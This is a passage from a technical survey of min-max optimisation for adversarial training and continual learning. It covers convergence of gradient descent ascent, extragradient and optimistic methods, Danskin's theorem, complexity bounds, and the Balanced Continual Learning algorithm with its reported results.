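The adversary does the same with the signs reversed. In effect, each player assumes that its gradient will change by as much in the next step as it did in the last, and acts on the predicted value. De Montbrun and Renault (2022), in *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games*, prove that with suitable step sizes this method converges exponentially fast in every unconstrained zero-sum bilinear game. (A bilinear game is one whose cost is linear in each player's variables while the other's stay fixed.)

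| Steps on θδ, with α = 0.1 | Factor on squared distance per step | Distance after 100 steps | Gradients per player per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.01 | 1.64 | 1 |
| Alternating | 1 on average | Between 0.98 and 1.03 | 1 |
| Extragradient | 0.9901 | 0.61 | 2 |
| Optimistic | About 0.9899 in the long run | 0.61 | 1 |

### Guarantees in monotone games

Most guarantees for the last iterate assume that the game is monotone. Let z be the pair (θ, δ) and let F(z) = (∇_θ f, −∇_δ f), so that players with equal step sizes move in the direction −F(z). The game is monotone if

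⟨F(z) − F(w), z − w⟩ ≥ 0 for all pairs z and w.

Every convex-concave game has this property, as Shen and Kılınç-Karzan (2026) explain in *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities*. If w is a saddle point where both gradients are zero, the property means the direction of movement at z never points away from w. The game θδ satisfies the condition with equality, because the inner product is always zero.

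Suppose also that F is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that it changes by at most L times the distance moved. The classical analysis of the extragradient method shows that, for α below 1/L,

‖z_{k+1} − z*‖² ≤ ‖z_k − z*‖² − (1 − α²L²) ‖z_k − z̄_k‖²,

where z* is a solution and z̄_k is the trial point. Squared distance to z* therefore falls at every step until the players reach a solution. In θδ, L is 1 and the two sides are equal, which gives the factor 0.9901 again.

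This quantity cannot be monitored during training because z* is unknown. In *A Lyapunov analysis of Korpelevich's extragradient method with fast and flexible extensions*, Upadhyaya, Latafat and Giselsson (2025) construct a Lyapunov function that can be computed without knowing the solution. Without constraints, it is ‖F(z_k)‖², the squared length of the two players' gradients combined. They prove that it never rises and that it falls faster than 1/k, so the length itself falls faster than 1/√k.

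This result is compatible with a lower bound from 2020 because the hardest game for that bound depends on the number of steps, T. Shen and Kılınç-Karzan recount that Golowich and colleagues proved a last-iterate rate of 1/√T for the extragradient method and showed that it was the best possible. Suppose the cost is cθδ, the players start at distance 1, and c = 1/(α√T). After T steps the distance has shrunk only to about 0.61, and the gradient still has length 0.61/(α√T). But for any fixed c, the gradient eventually shrinks exponentially.

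Most of these guarantees also require the player to know L to choose α. Shen and Kılınç-Karzan remove this requirement with an extragradient method that adjusts its own step size. Its last iterate still converges faster than 1/√T, and versions with a line search handle games in which no single L holds everywhere. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) proves a faster, linear rate for a narrower class, harmonic games, which are games of conflict such as matching pennies. At a linear rate, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The paper also reports that Orabona (2026) proved last-iterate convergence, without a rate, for an optimistic method in convex-concave games.

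None of these theorems applies directly to a learner that trains a neural network, because its cost is not convex in θ. For example, monotonicity fails for the cost −θ² + 5θδ − δ². With w at the origin, the inner product is 2δ² − 2θ², which is negative where |θ| > |δ|. In that region, players with equal step sizes start by moving away from the solution.

### A faster adversary

The function −θ² + 5θδ − δ² has a local minimax point at the origin that is not a saddle point. The rows of M are (2, −5) and (5τ, −2τ). With equal rates, τ = 1, the eigenvalues of M are ±i√21, so in continuous time the players follow closed loops around the origin. With discrete steps of any positive size, they spiral outwards.

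When the adversary's step is four times the learner's (τ = 4), the eigenvalues become −3 ± i√75. Their real part is negative and |λ|² = 9 + 75 = 84, so the players converge if the learner's step is below 2 · 3/84 = 1/14.

The ratio of the two rates matters because the direction that benefits the learner depends on whether the adversary has responded. While δ is near zero, the learner gains by moving away from θ = 0, but once the adversary has responded, it gains by moving back. If the adversary moves fast enough, it stays close to its best response, so the effect pulling the learner back is stronger. At equal rates, the two effects cancel exactly.

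| Timescale ratio τ | Eigenvalues at the origin | Upper limit on the learner's step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 ± 3.20i | No step works |
| 1 | ±4.58i | No step works |
| 4 | −3 ± 8.66i | 0.071 |
| 10 | −9 ± 11.36i | 0.086 |
| 100 | −11.2 and −186.8 | 0.011 |

A very large ratio forces the learner to take tiny steps. At τ = 100, the adversary's direction of movement has an eigenvalue near −2τ, so larger steps would make the adversary overshoot. The other eigenvalue approaches −10.5, the negative of the Schur complement, so the learner behaves almost as if it were descending on Φ.

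At τ = 4, the function 40θ² − 20θδ + 7δ² is a Lyapunov function. It is positive away from the origin and changes at the rate −240θ² − 12δ² in continuous time, so it falls everywhere except at the origin. Squared distance from the origin is not a Lyapunov function, because the learner's first move from (1, 0) is outwards, which initially increases the distance. A standard theorem, which Fiez and Ratliff use, guarantees that a quadratic Lyapunov function exists whenever all eigenvalues of M have negative real parts.

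Many training algorithms use the same step size for both players but give the adversary several steps for each of the learner's. Jin and colleagues note that for small steps this is essentially equivalent to a larger timescale ratio τ. Raghavan and Balaprakash's graph experiments use ten ascent steps per descent step, which would correspond to τ of about 10 if both players' steps were small and equal in size.

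### Where gradient descent ascent can settle

Daskalakis and Panageas study which stationary points attract the players when both use the same small step size. They prove that the set of starting points from which play converges to an unstable point has zero volume, so a random start almost never leads to one. Every local saddle point that passes the strict second-derivative test is stable, but some stable points are not saddle points.

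Their example is the cost −θ²/8 + 0.6θδ − δ²/2. The eigenvalues of the gradient dynamics at the origin are −0.2 and −0.55, so the players converge there. But with δ fixed at zero, the cost is −θ²/8, and the learner could lower it by moving away from the origin. The origin is still a local minimax point, which is a solution if the learner moves first, because the Schur complement, −0.25 + 0.36 = 0.11, is positive.

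Other stable points make no sense for either order of play. Fiez and Ratliff give a family of such games, one of which is

θ₁² + 2θ₁δ₁ + ½δ₁² − ½θ₂² + 2θ₂δ₂ − δ₂².

At equal rates, all the eigenvalues at the origin have real part −½, so the players converge to it. But the origin is not even a local best reply for the adversary, which could raise the objective by moving δ₁ in either direction. The origin would also not be a solution if the adversary moved first instead, because the learner could lower the objective by moving θ₂. Once τ exceeds 2, the origin becomes unstable and the players move away from it.

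Jin and colleagues show that this happens in general as τ tends to infinity. In that limit, the stable points are exactly the strict local minimax points, except possibly where f_δδ is singular. A learner can't use an infinite ratio, but Fiez and Ratliff give a corresponding result for finite ratios. Suppose that neither f_δδ nor the Schur complement is singular at a stationary point. Then the point is stable for all ratios above some finite threshold if and only if it is a strict local minimax point. Any other point that is stable at equal rates becomes unstable for all ratios above some finite value.

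When each player controls one number and both curvatures are negative, the threshold at a strict local minimax point is f_θθ / f_δδ. It is 1 for −θ² + 5θδ − δ² and 3 for −3θ² + 5θδ − δ². In general, Fiez and Ratliff compute the threshold from the second derivatives at the solution, which are not available to a learner before it reaches the solution. In continual learning, a new task can move the solution and change those derivatives, so a ratio that worked for one task may be too small for the next.

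Extragradient and optimistic steps do not remove the need for unequal rates. Zhang and colleagues prove that both methods converge locally to every non-degenerate local saddle point, but find that convergence to local minimax points requires two different step sizes, one of which cannot be arbitrarily small. For example, −3θ² + 5θδ − δ² has eigenvalues 2 ± 3i at equal rates, and their positive real part means that ordinary gradient steps move away from the origin. Small extragradient steps follow almost the same path, so they move away too.

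The case that the theorems exclude, where f_δδ has no inverse, matters for continual learning because Krishnan and Balaprakash's H is linear in δ. The cost θ⁴/4 − θ²/2 + θδ is also linear in δ and has a local minimax point at the origin, where the rows of M are (1, −1) and (τ, 0). The eigenvalues of M always add up to 1, so at least one has a positive real part, and gradient descent ascent does not converge to the origin at any step-size ratio. Extragradient can converge to it if the adversary's step is large enough. With a learner's step of 0.1 and an adversary's step of 2.5, errors near the origin shrink by about 3% per step in the long run. If both steps are made much smaller at the same ratio, extragradient no longer converges to the origin.

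Even when every stable point is a good solution, the players may not reach one. Fiez and Ratliff point out that a game can also have limit cycles, closed loops that the players follow forever.

### Adversarial training that misses its equilibrium

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) shows that play can cycle in a simple model of adversarial training. The learner fits a linear classifier with hinge loss and a penalty on large weights. The adversary may shift each input feature by up to ε. They take turns, each playing an exact best response to the other's last move.

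The cycling comes from what the paper calls non-robust features, whose average value is within ε of zero. Suppose a feature averages 0.01 for the label +1 and −0.01 for the label −1, and ε is 0.02. If the classifier gives this feature a positive weight, the adversary shifts it by 0.02 against the label, so its average for +1 becomes −0.01. The learner retrains on the shifted data and gives the feature a negative weight. The adversary then shifts it the other way, to an average of 0.03, and the learner makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that if there are enough non-robust features and the penalty is strong enough, the weights never converge.

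Yet the game has an equilibrium, and every equilibrium has the same classifier. In one equilibrium, the adversary shifts a non-robust feature by only 0.01, which makes the feature's average zero for both labels. The feature then doesn't help the learner predict the label, so the learner gives it zero weight. The same happens to every other non-robust feature, which makes the classifier robust.

Best replies do not lead to the equilibrium because the adversary is indifferent there. Once a feature has zero weight, every shift of it produces the same loss, so the adversary has no reason to choose 0.01 over 0.02. But only a shift of 0.01 keeps the learner from using the feature again.

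The learner can avoid the cycle by minimising Φ directly. For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation has a simple formula, and substituting it into the loss leaves an ordinary minimisation problem. Balcan and colleagues compared the two approaches on artificial data with one robust feature that agreed with the label 70% of the time and about 2,000 non-robust ones. Alternating training classified every clean input correctly but had zero accuracy under attack. Direct minimisation scored about 70% on both clean and attacked inputs, which matches the accuracy possible with the robust feature alone.

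They also trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, with an attack budget of about a quarter of each pixel's range. After ten rounds of five gradient steps each, accuracy under attack was about 80% for direct minimisation and 20% for alternating training. When the learner took one step per round, the two methods performed about equally well. A second step reduced the alternating method's accuracy under attack by 10%, and a third brought the reduction to almost 20%.

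Danskin's theorem explains the one-step result, which Balcan and colleagues found surprising. If the adversary has just made its best reply, the learner's first gradient step is also a step down Φ. Later steps in the same round are not, because they keep lowering the objective against a perturbation that the adversary will soon change. In Krishnan and Balaprakash's stability proof, the learner minimises fully in each round, which is the version that cycles here.

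It is unclear how far this carries over to neural networks. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) notes that existing proofs about the equilibria of adversarial training rely on toy models, such as linear classifiers with Gaussian features, and that the training dynamics of practical networks are hard to analyse.

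## Proving convergence when the cost is not convex

Eigenvalue tests apply only near a solution. To prove that play makes progress from an arbitrary start, theorists need to measure how far any pair is from being a solution. They use the duality gap for convex-concave costs and mostly use the slope of the worst-case cost Φ(θ) for neural networks. This slope needs a careful definition because Φ can have sharp corners.

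### The duality gap

The duality gap of a pair (θ′, δ′) is

max_δ f(θ′, δ) − min_θ f(θ, δ′).

This total gain from switching to best replies is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a saddle point. For the cost θδ, with θ and δ each between −1 and 1, the gain at (θ′, δ′) is |θ′| + |δ′|.

Simultaneous gradient steps spiral outwards in this game, but their average still approaches the saddle point. The proof covers every convex-concave cost on closed, bounded and convex sets. As before, let z be the pair (θ, δ) and let −F(z) be the players' joint direction of movement. Let G be the largest length of F and D the largest distance between two allowed pairs. For any fixed comparison pair z, one step of size α gives

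‖z_{k+1} − z‖² ≤ ‖z_k − z‖² − 2α⟨F(z_k), z_k − z⟩ + α²G².

Because f is convex in θ and concave in δ, the inner product is at least f(θ_k, δ) − f(θ, δ_k). Now add the inequality over T steps. The squared distances cancel except for the first and the last, and the cost at the average position is at least as good for each player as the average of the costs. The duality gap of the average is therefore at most

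D²/(2αT) + αG²/2,

which equals DG/√T when α = D/(G√T). For θδ on the square, DG is 4, so a gap of 0.01 may take 160,000 steps. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2024), in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, cite the same 1/ε² rate for equal, decreasing step sizes. (In this section, ε is the accuracy a method must reach, not a budget.)

Neither part of this argument carries over to neural networks. The averaging step needs convexity, and the gap may not be able to approach zero. In the game (θ − δ)² on the same square, the min-max value is 1 and the max-min value is 0, so the gap is at least 1 everywhere.

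### Danskin's theorem and its misuse

A learner that expects a best reply can instead try to lower Φ directly. Danskin's theorem gives the slope of Φ. Cevher (2023), in *Lecture 11*, lists its conditions: the adversary's set of moves is closed and bounded, f is continuous, and the gradient ∇_θ f exists everywhere and is continuous in both variables. Then the slope of Φ at θ in a direction d is

max ⟨d, ∇_θ f(θ, δ*)⟩ over all best replies δ* to θ.

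If one reply is the unique best, this reduces to the gradient of f with that reply held fixed. If several replies tie for best, the maximum is taken over all of them.

In the game (θ − δ)², a gradient descent step can raise the worst-case cost Φ. At θ = 0, the adversary's best replies are δ = 1 and δ = −1, which tie, and Φ is 1. Suppose the attack returns δ = 1. The gradient in θ is then −2, so a descent step of size α moves the learner to θ = 2α. The adversary's best reply switches to δ = −1, and Φ rises to (1 + 2α)² for every α > 0. Danskin's formula correctly gives a slope of +2 in both directions, because θ = 0 is already the minimum of Φ.

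The same trouble can occur away from a minimum. Suppose there is a second parameter and the cost is (θ₁ − δ)² + θ₂²/2. At θ = (0, 1), the adversary's two best replies give the gradients (−2, 1) and (2, 1). A descent step of size 0.1 using the first gradient moves the learner to (0.2, 0.9) and raises Φ from 1.5 to 1.845. The same step using the average of the two gradients, (0, 1), lowers Φ to 1.405.

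Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary of Danskin's theorem that the gradient at a single best reply gives a descent direction whenever it is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) refuted this with a counterexample. Like the average above, the paper's method, Danskin's Descent Direction, combines the gradients of several adversarial examples, and it searches for the best weights. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, it raised robustness faster early in training than the standard attack-based method and was more stable. But the standard method did better on networks with two common components, ReLU activations and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why.

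Cevher, a co-author of that work, remarks that the lack of a descent direction does not seem to matter in practice. One likely reason is that exact ties are rare. Φ is differentiable at almost every θ if the steepness of f is bounded. A smaller step also helps near a tie. From θ = 0.01 in the one-parameter game, a step size of 0.1 moves the learner across the corner to θ = −0.192 and raises Φ from 1.02 to 1.42, while a step size of 0.001 lowers Φ.

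### Measuring progress at a corner

The size of the gradient is a poor measure of progress when Φ has corners. At θ = 0.01 in the same game, the slope of Φ is 2.02, although the minimum is only 0.01 away. The slope stays near 2 however close the learner gets to the minimum.

The usual remedy is the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of Φ. Suppose f is L-smooth, meaning that its gradient is Lipschitz with constant L. The envelope is

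m(θ) = min_θ′ [ Φ(θ′) + L‖θ′ − θ‖² ].

The Moreau envelope m(θ) is the minimum over θ′ of Φ(θ′) plus the penalty L‖θ − θ′‖². Because f is smooth, Φ is weakly convex, meaning that Φ(θ) + (L/2)‖θ‖² is convex. The minimising θ′ is therefore unique, and m has a gradient everywhere, equal to 2L(θ − θ′).

Theorists call θ near-stationary to accuracy ε if ‖∇m(θ)‖ ≤ ε. Φ then has a subgradient of length at most ε at some point within ε/(2L) of θ. At a corner, the subgradients are the weighted averages of the gradients from the tied replies. In the example, L is 4 and m(θ) = 1 + 4θ² for |θ| up to 1/4. The envelope's gradient in this range is 8θ, which is 0.08 at θ = 0.01 and approaches zero as θ does.

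A near-stationary point may be a saddle point or even a local maximum of Φ. For costs that are strongly concave in δ, Luo and colleagues use second derivatives to avoid points where Φ clearly curves downward. Their method takes a number of rounds proportional to ε^(−3/2).

### How many gradients a learner needs

Lin and colleagues proved convergence rates for gradient descent ascent with a fast adversary. Their proof allows f to be any smooth function of θ, but f must be concave in δ, the set of perturbations must be convex and bounded, and Φ must be bounded below. If f is concave but not strongly concave in δ, its gradient with respect to θ must also be bounded.

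A cost is strongly concave in δ if it curves downward by at least some μ > 0 in every direction of δ. The condition number κ = L/μ measures how uneven the adversary's problem is. Lin and colleagues show that the learner reaches accuracy ε after computing a number of gradients proportional to κ²/ε².

A rough calculation explains the factor κ². Let the adversary's step size be 1/L.

1. Each ascent step shrinks the adversary's distance from its best reply by a factor of about 1 − 1/κ.
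2. When the learner moves by s, the best reply moves by up to κs.
3. These effects balance at a distance of about κ²s, where the learner's gradient is wrong by up to Lκ²s.
4. Since s is the learner's step size times its gradient, the error stays small relative to the gradient only if the step size is well below 1/(Lκ²).

The timescale ratio must therefore be of order κ². At that step size, descent on Φ takes about Lκ²Δ/ε² steps, where Δ is the initial value of Φ minus its minimum.

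Without strong concavity, a tiny change in the learner's choice can make the adversary's best reply jump. For example, if the cost is θδ with δ between −1 and 1, the best reply jumps from −1 to 1 as θ rises past zero. Lin and colleagues' bound then increases to 1/ε⁶. When gradients are noisy, such as those computed from small batches of data, their bounds are κ³/ε⁴ with strong concavity and 1/ε⁸ without it.

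Better methods now exist, and for smooth costs theorists have largely settled the best possible rates.

| Cost in δ | Gradients | Gradient descent ascent | Best rate known in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave | Exact | κ²/ε² | √κ/ε² |
| Strongly concave | Noisy | κ³/ε⁴ | κ/ε⁴ |
| Concave | Exact | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε³ |
| Concave | Noisy | 1/ε⁸ | 1/ε⁶ |

For a concave cost with exact gradients, halving ε multiplies the bound by 64 for gradient descent ascent but by only 8 for the best methods.

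Matching lower bounds show that no method of a broad class can improve on the last column, apart from constants. *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Wu, Gu and Yang, 2026) proves the two bounds for concave costs, and *Tight Lower Bounds for Stochastic Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and Yang, 2026) proves the one for strongly concave costs with noise. Both papers construct a cost whose coordinates a method can reach only in sequence. The method starts at zero and can change a coordinate only after some gradient has a nonzero entry there. Each gradient reveals at most one new coordinate, and Φ stays steep until the method reaches the last one. Wu, Gu and Yang insert a series of the adversary's coordinates between each consecutive pair of the learner's, so the method needs more gradients to reach the end than in ordinary minimisation.

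Until recently, the fastest methods for concave costs solved an inner game almost completely before each move of the learner. *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (Zhang, Xu and So, 2026) avoids this by penalising the learner's distance from a moving centre and the size of δ, which gives the modified game a single saddle point. In each round, the players take an extragradient step towards that point and the centre moves slightly, which takes at most three gradient evaluations. If the goal is only that both players' own gradients nearly vanish, the method needs 1/ε^(5/2) gradient evaluations, which is the best possible rate.

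Krishnan and Balaprakash's H is linear, and therefore concave, in δ. The rates for concave costs would apply to H if the network were smooth and the budget convex and bounded. Because the learner runs the adversary, it could also make H strongly concave by subtracting (μ/2)‖δ‖², which would change the worst-case cost by at most μR²/2 for perturbations of length at most R. However, the published algorithm replaces H with a computable expression that need not be concave in δ, so these rates do not cover the algorithm.

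ReLU networks are not smooth either. For non-smooth costs, Lin and colleagues prove rates of about 1/ε⁶ in the strongly concave case and 1/ε⁸ in the concave case. They still assume the cost is weakly convex in θ. This rules out upward-pointing kinks, such as the peak of −|θ|, which a ReLU network's loss can have.

### Conditions weaker than concavity

The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition allows some costs that are not concave in δ. It requires

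‖∇_δ f(θ, δ)‖² ≥ 2μ [Φ(θ) − f(θ, δ)]

for some μ > 0. The adversary's gradient must be large whenever it still has much to gain, so gradient ascent cannot stall below the maximum. For example, −δ² − 3 sin²δ meets the condition although it is not concave. According to Zhang, Wu and Yang, a 2026 result by Pan and Li shows that exact first-order methods need on the order of κ/ε² gradients under this condition, which matches the best known method. Weakening strong concavity in this way therefore costs a factor of √κ.

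These results assume that δ is unlimited. If δ has a budget, the adversary can get stuck at the edge of the allowed set even though its gradient is large. For example, if the cost is (θ − δ)² with θ = 0.5 and |δ| ≤ 1, ascent from δ = 0.9 stops at δ = 1, where the cost is 0.25, although δ = −1 would give 2.25. A useful version of the condition must therefore measure how far the adversary moves after its step is projected back onto the allowed set.

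The weak Minty condition concerns both players together. It requires a solution z* and a number ρ ≥ 0 such that

⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ −ρ‖F(z)‖² for every pair z.

When ρ = 0, this is the ordinary Minty condition, under which the players' joint direction never points away from z*. A positive ρ allows that direction to point away from z* by a limited amount.

A short calculation shows why extragradient can tolerate this. Take a trial step of size α ≤ 1/L to z̄, then a real step of size β from z using F(z̄). Smoothness gives 2⟨F(z̄), F(z)⟩ ≥ ‖F(z̄)‖². Combining this with the weak Minty condition at z̄ gives

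‖z_next − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − β(α − 2ρ − β)‖F(z̄)‖².

The distance to z* falls if β is less than α − 2ρ. Since α is at most 1/L, a suitable β exists only if ρ < 1/(2L). The cost −θ² + 7θδ − δ² is not convex in θ but meets this condition, with ρ = 0.044 and 1/(2L) = 0.056. If the coupling is 5 instead of 7, the smallest possible ρ is 0.095, which is above the limit of 0.071. Extragradient with small equal steps still converges for this cost, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

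A neural network is unlikely to meet the weak Minty condition over its whole parameter space. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their connections, gives different parameters for the same function, so a solution usually has many copies. At a small distance u from another stationary pair z′, the left side of the condition changes in proportion to u, and for a typical z′ it is negative in some directions. The allowance ρ‖F(z)‖² is of order u², so the condition fails in those directions when u is small enough. It may still hold in a region around one solution.

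An approximate Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition for the adversary seems more plausible when the perturbation budget is small. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from many random perturbations and found that the final losses on trained networks were tightly concentrated, which suggests that most local maxima have similar losses. But this evidence concerns typical attacks on particular networks and does not exclude a rare perturbation that does much more damage.

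### Adversaries that miss the maximum

Jin and colleagues analyse a learner that runs gradient descent on a cost with bounded steepness, against attacks that each come within an error a of the largest possible cost. The expected squared gradient of the Moreau envelope is at most 4La plus a term that falls as 1/√T. Training longer shrinks only the second term. With L = 1 and a = 0.01, the bound on the root-mean-square gradient levels off at 0.2, and making it ten times smaller requires attacks with a hundredth of the error.

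The guarantee is useless if the attack returns a local maximum far below the global one. For (θ − δ)² at θ = 0.5, an attack that returns δ = 1 gives a cost 2 below the maximum and pushes the learner towards 1, which raises Φ. An attack that returns δ = 0.5 is no better, because the gradient there is zero, so the learner stops with a worst-case cost of 2.25. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns of the same failure, in which a suboptimal attack can give a zero direction at a point where descent should continue.

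The attack does have a guarantee for a narrow class of problems. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora have the adversary maximise a mirrored version of the training loss, which is a lower bound on the classification error. They prove that this attack converges for two-layer networks. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, they also bound the total number of training steps for any network width and any starting weights.

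The choice of loss matters because an adversary can maximise the training loss without causing an error. Cevher gives an example with four classes, of which the first is correct. One perturbation gives the probabilities (0.49, 0.51, 0, 0) and another gives (0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25). Only the first perturbation causes an error, but the second has a higher cross-entropy loss, 1.35 against 0.71.

Fiez, Ratliff and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, take a different approach and stop assuming a perfect adversary. Their adversary has a fixed list of attack algorithms A₁, …, A_k and uses whichever works best. The learner then minimises

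g(θ) = max_i f(θ, A_i(θ)),

averaged over any randomness in the attacks. Since A_i(θ) depends on θ, the learner's gradient includes the effect of its own move on the attack's output. If f and the algorithms are smooth enough, stochastic descent on g finds a near-stationary point within about 1/ε⁴ steps, without requiring f to be concave in δ. In expectation, the Moreau envelope of g falls almost steadily, so the method cannot cycle.

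The game θδ shows why the cycling stops. If the adversary restarts near zero each time and takes ten ascent steps of size 0.1, its reply is θ plus the starting value. If the starting values average zero, then g(θ) = θ², so the learner can descend to zero. If the learner ignores its effect on the reply, its expected gradient is θ instead of 2θ, so it moves half as fast. Fiez and colleagues saw the same difference in speed on a closely related game.

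The guarantee weakens as attacks get longer. If the ascent step size times L is 0.1, the bound on how far the attack's output can move per unit change in θ is 1.1^T after T steps. That is 2.6 for ten steps but 45 for forty, which is roughly the number of steps that Fiez and colleagues give for adversarial training. They found no exponential growth in their experiments. A more serious limitation is that the theory excludes the standard attack, because bringing δ back within a budget after each step makes the algorithm non-smooth. Their test on handwritten digits therefore used ten steps of ascent with no budget. Training with the full gradient gave better robustness than training that ignored the learner's effect on the attack, and the benefit extended to other attacks of similar strength. But g(θ) never exceeds Φ(θ), so an attacker with a better algorithm may still cause a higher cost.

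### What no efficient method can do in general

Proving convergence without convexity seems to require some structural assumption. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2021), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, study approximate local saddle points, where neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most r. They take r below √(2ε/L), where L bounds the curvature of the cost, so that curvature changes the cost by less than ε over that distance. Any point where neither player has a first-order gain is then an approximate local saddle point, and at least one such point always exists.

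Finding one is nevertheless PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. The paper also proves, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that a method that uses only values and gradients of f needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of 1/ε, L, the steepness of f and the number of variables. In ordinary minimisation, the number of queries needed to find an approximate local minimum in the same sense grows only as L/ε.

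These proofs use linear constraints under which the learner's choice of θ limits which δ the adversary may pick. A perturbation budget normally doesn't depend on θ, so the proofs left open whether adversarial training was equally hard. In 2025 Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved PPAD-hardness when each variable has its own fixed range, which covers a perturbation budget for each coordinate combined with limits on each weight.

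These hardness results apply to worst-case smooth costs, and neural networks may be easier. They don't contradict the convergence rates for costs that are concave in δ, because concavity makes the adversary's problem tractable. They rule out a general proof that gradient play quickly finds even an approximate local saddle point for every smooth cost, unless PPAD problems are easy.

### When the cost changes between tasks

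All the guarantees so far assume a fixed f. In continual learning, a new task usually moves the balance point, so the learner must also track it. The tracking error is the distance between the current pair and the current balance point.

Suppose each step multiplies this distance by q < 1, each task lasts N steps, and each new task moves the solution by at most J. The tracking error at the end of a task then settles at no more than

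q^N J / (1 − q^N).

For extragradient on θδ with a step size of 0.1, q² is 0.9901. If each new task shifts the game's saddle point, the limit is 0.29J for tasks of 300 steps and 0.007J for tasks of 1,000 steps. The error can be larger by J at the start of each task.

For a cost that is not convex in θ, a similar calculation works with the height of Φ. Suppose the adversary always gives its best reply, Φ is smooth, and the learner's step size α is small enough that each step lowers Φ by at least (α/2)‖∇Φ‖². Let v be the most that a new task can raise Φ at any θ. Adding up the falls and rises over K tasks shows that the average squared gradient is at most

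2Δ/(αKN) + 2v/(αN),

where Δ is the initial height of Φ above its lowest value on any task. More tasks shrink the first term but not the second. Only longer training on each task, or smaller changes between tasks, can do that.

Zhang, Xu and So's method also follows a moving saddle point, but that point moves because of the learner's own progress. Each shift of the centre lowers the modified cost, and in their proof this decrease offsets the extra tracking error. A new task moves the saddle point without such a decrease, so their proof does not cover task changes.

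Dynamic regret measures the same difficulty in terms of cost. It sums Φ_t(θ_t) − min_θ Φ_t(θ) over all steps, where Φ_t is the worst-case cost at step t. Static regret instead compares the learner with the best single θ for the whole sequence. If Φ_t(θ) = (θ − c_t)² and c_t alternates between 0 and 1, a learner that stays at 0.5 has almost no static regret over a long run, but its dynamic regret grows by 0.25 at every step.

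For convex Φ_t, the argument for the duality gap also bounds dynamic regret. The comparison point now moves along with the minimum, over a total distance P. This adds at most 2DP to D² in the first term, so the average regret over T steps is at most

(D² + 2DP)/(2αT) + αG²/2,

where D and G now refer to the learner alone. With a well-chosen α, the average tends to zero only if P grows more slowly than T. A stream in which every task lasts equally long and moves the minimum equally far does not meet this condition.

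Low dynamic regret prevents forgetting only if Φ_t includes the old tasks. In the toy model of lions and cats without an adversary, a learner that ends at (2, 1) has zero regret on cats although it has forgotten lions. On the combined cost L₁ + L₂, whose minimum is zero at (1, 2), the learner's regret is 1 at every step it stays at (2, 1).

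## Perturbations the learner creates for its own training

In the methods below, the learner perturbs its own data during training to forget less and adapt better to new tasks, which can be useful even if nobody attacks the model. Balanced Continual Learning, an algorithm Krishnan and Balaprakash built on their cost H in 2021, does this by playing against a simulated next task. Most later methods use perturbations without the zero-sum game.

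### One round of Balanced Continual Learning

The algorithm repeats five steps for each batch of new data.

1. The learner draws stored examples from its replay memory and mixes them with the new ones.
2. The adversary takes several gradient ascent steps on the inputs of this mixed batch while θ stays fixed.
3. The learner computes the cost on the altered inputs and subtracts the cost on the original ones.
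4. It copies its weights into a temporary network, trains the copy for a few descent steps, and subtracts the current cost from the copy's cost.
5. It adds both differences to the weighted current cost, which gives the computable stand-in for H, and takes a descent step with the real weights.

In the one-parameter model with one old and one new sample, the gradient of this stand-in at θ = 0.8 is 0.664, so a real step of size 0.1 moves θ to about 0.734. Plain replay would move it to 0.68.

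This calculation treats the copy's weights as a function of the real ones. If a program treated the copy's cost as a constant, then with β_k = 1 only the adversary's difference, J_k^δ(θ) − J_k(θ), would influence the update. That difference measures the model's sensitivity to changes in its inputs. It is smallest at θ = 0, where the model's output does not depend on its input and the model has forgotten the old sample. Lowering sensitivity helps only if another term rewards fitting the data.

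### The 2021 results

Krishnan and Balaprakash tested the algorithm on split-MNIST, on permuted-MNIST (where each task scrambles the digits' pixels differently) and on split-CIFAR100, which divides photos of 100 kinds of object into tasks. They used all three settings for each dataset and repeated every experiment five times. The networks made two passes over each task, with a buffer of 16,000 samples, which is large given that MNIST has only 60,000 training images.

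| Dataset and setting | With the adversary | Without it | Strong replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST, task-incremental | 99.52% | 97.73% | 99.41% |
| Split-MNIST, domain-incremental | 98.71% | 96.43% | 97.13% |
| Split-MNIST, class-incremental | 97.32% | 91.88% | 94.92% |
| Permuted-MNIST, task-incremental | 97.41% | 96.16% | 97.13% |
| Permuted-MNIST, domain-incremental | 97.51% | 96.08% | 96.75% |
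| Permuted-MNIST, class-incremental | 97.61% | 95.96% | 97.24% |
| Split-CIFAR100, task-incremental | 81.82% | 69.17% | 78.41% |
| Split-CIFAR100, domain-incremental | 62.11% | 51.82% | 51.81% |
| Split-CIFAR100, class-incremental | 69.27% | 52.82% | 51.28% |

The adversary raised accuracy in all nine experiments, by 1 to 5 points on digits and 10 to 16 points on photos. "Strong replay" is the better of two plain replay baselines. Its split-CIFAR100 scores come from a 2018 benchmark by Hsu and colleagues, so the 18-point lead in the last row may be partly due to differences in implementation.

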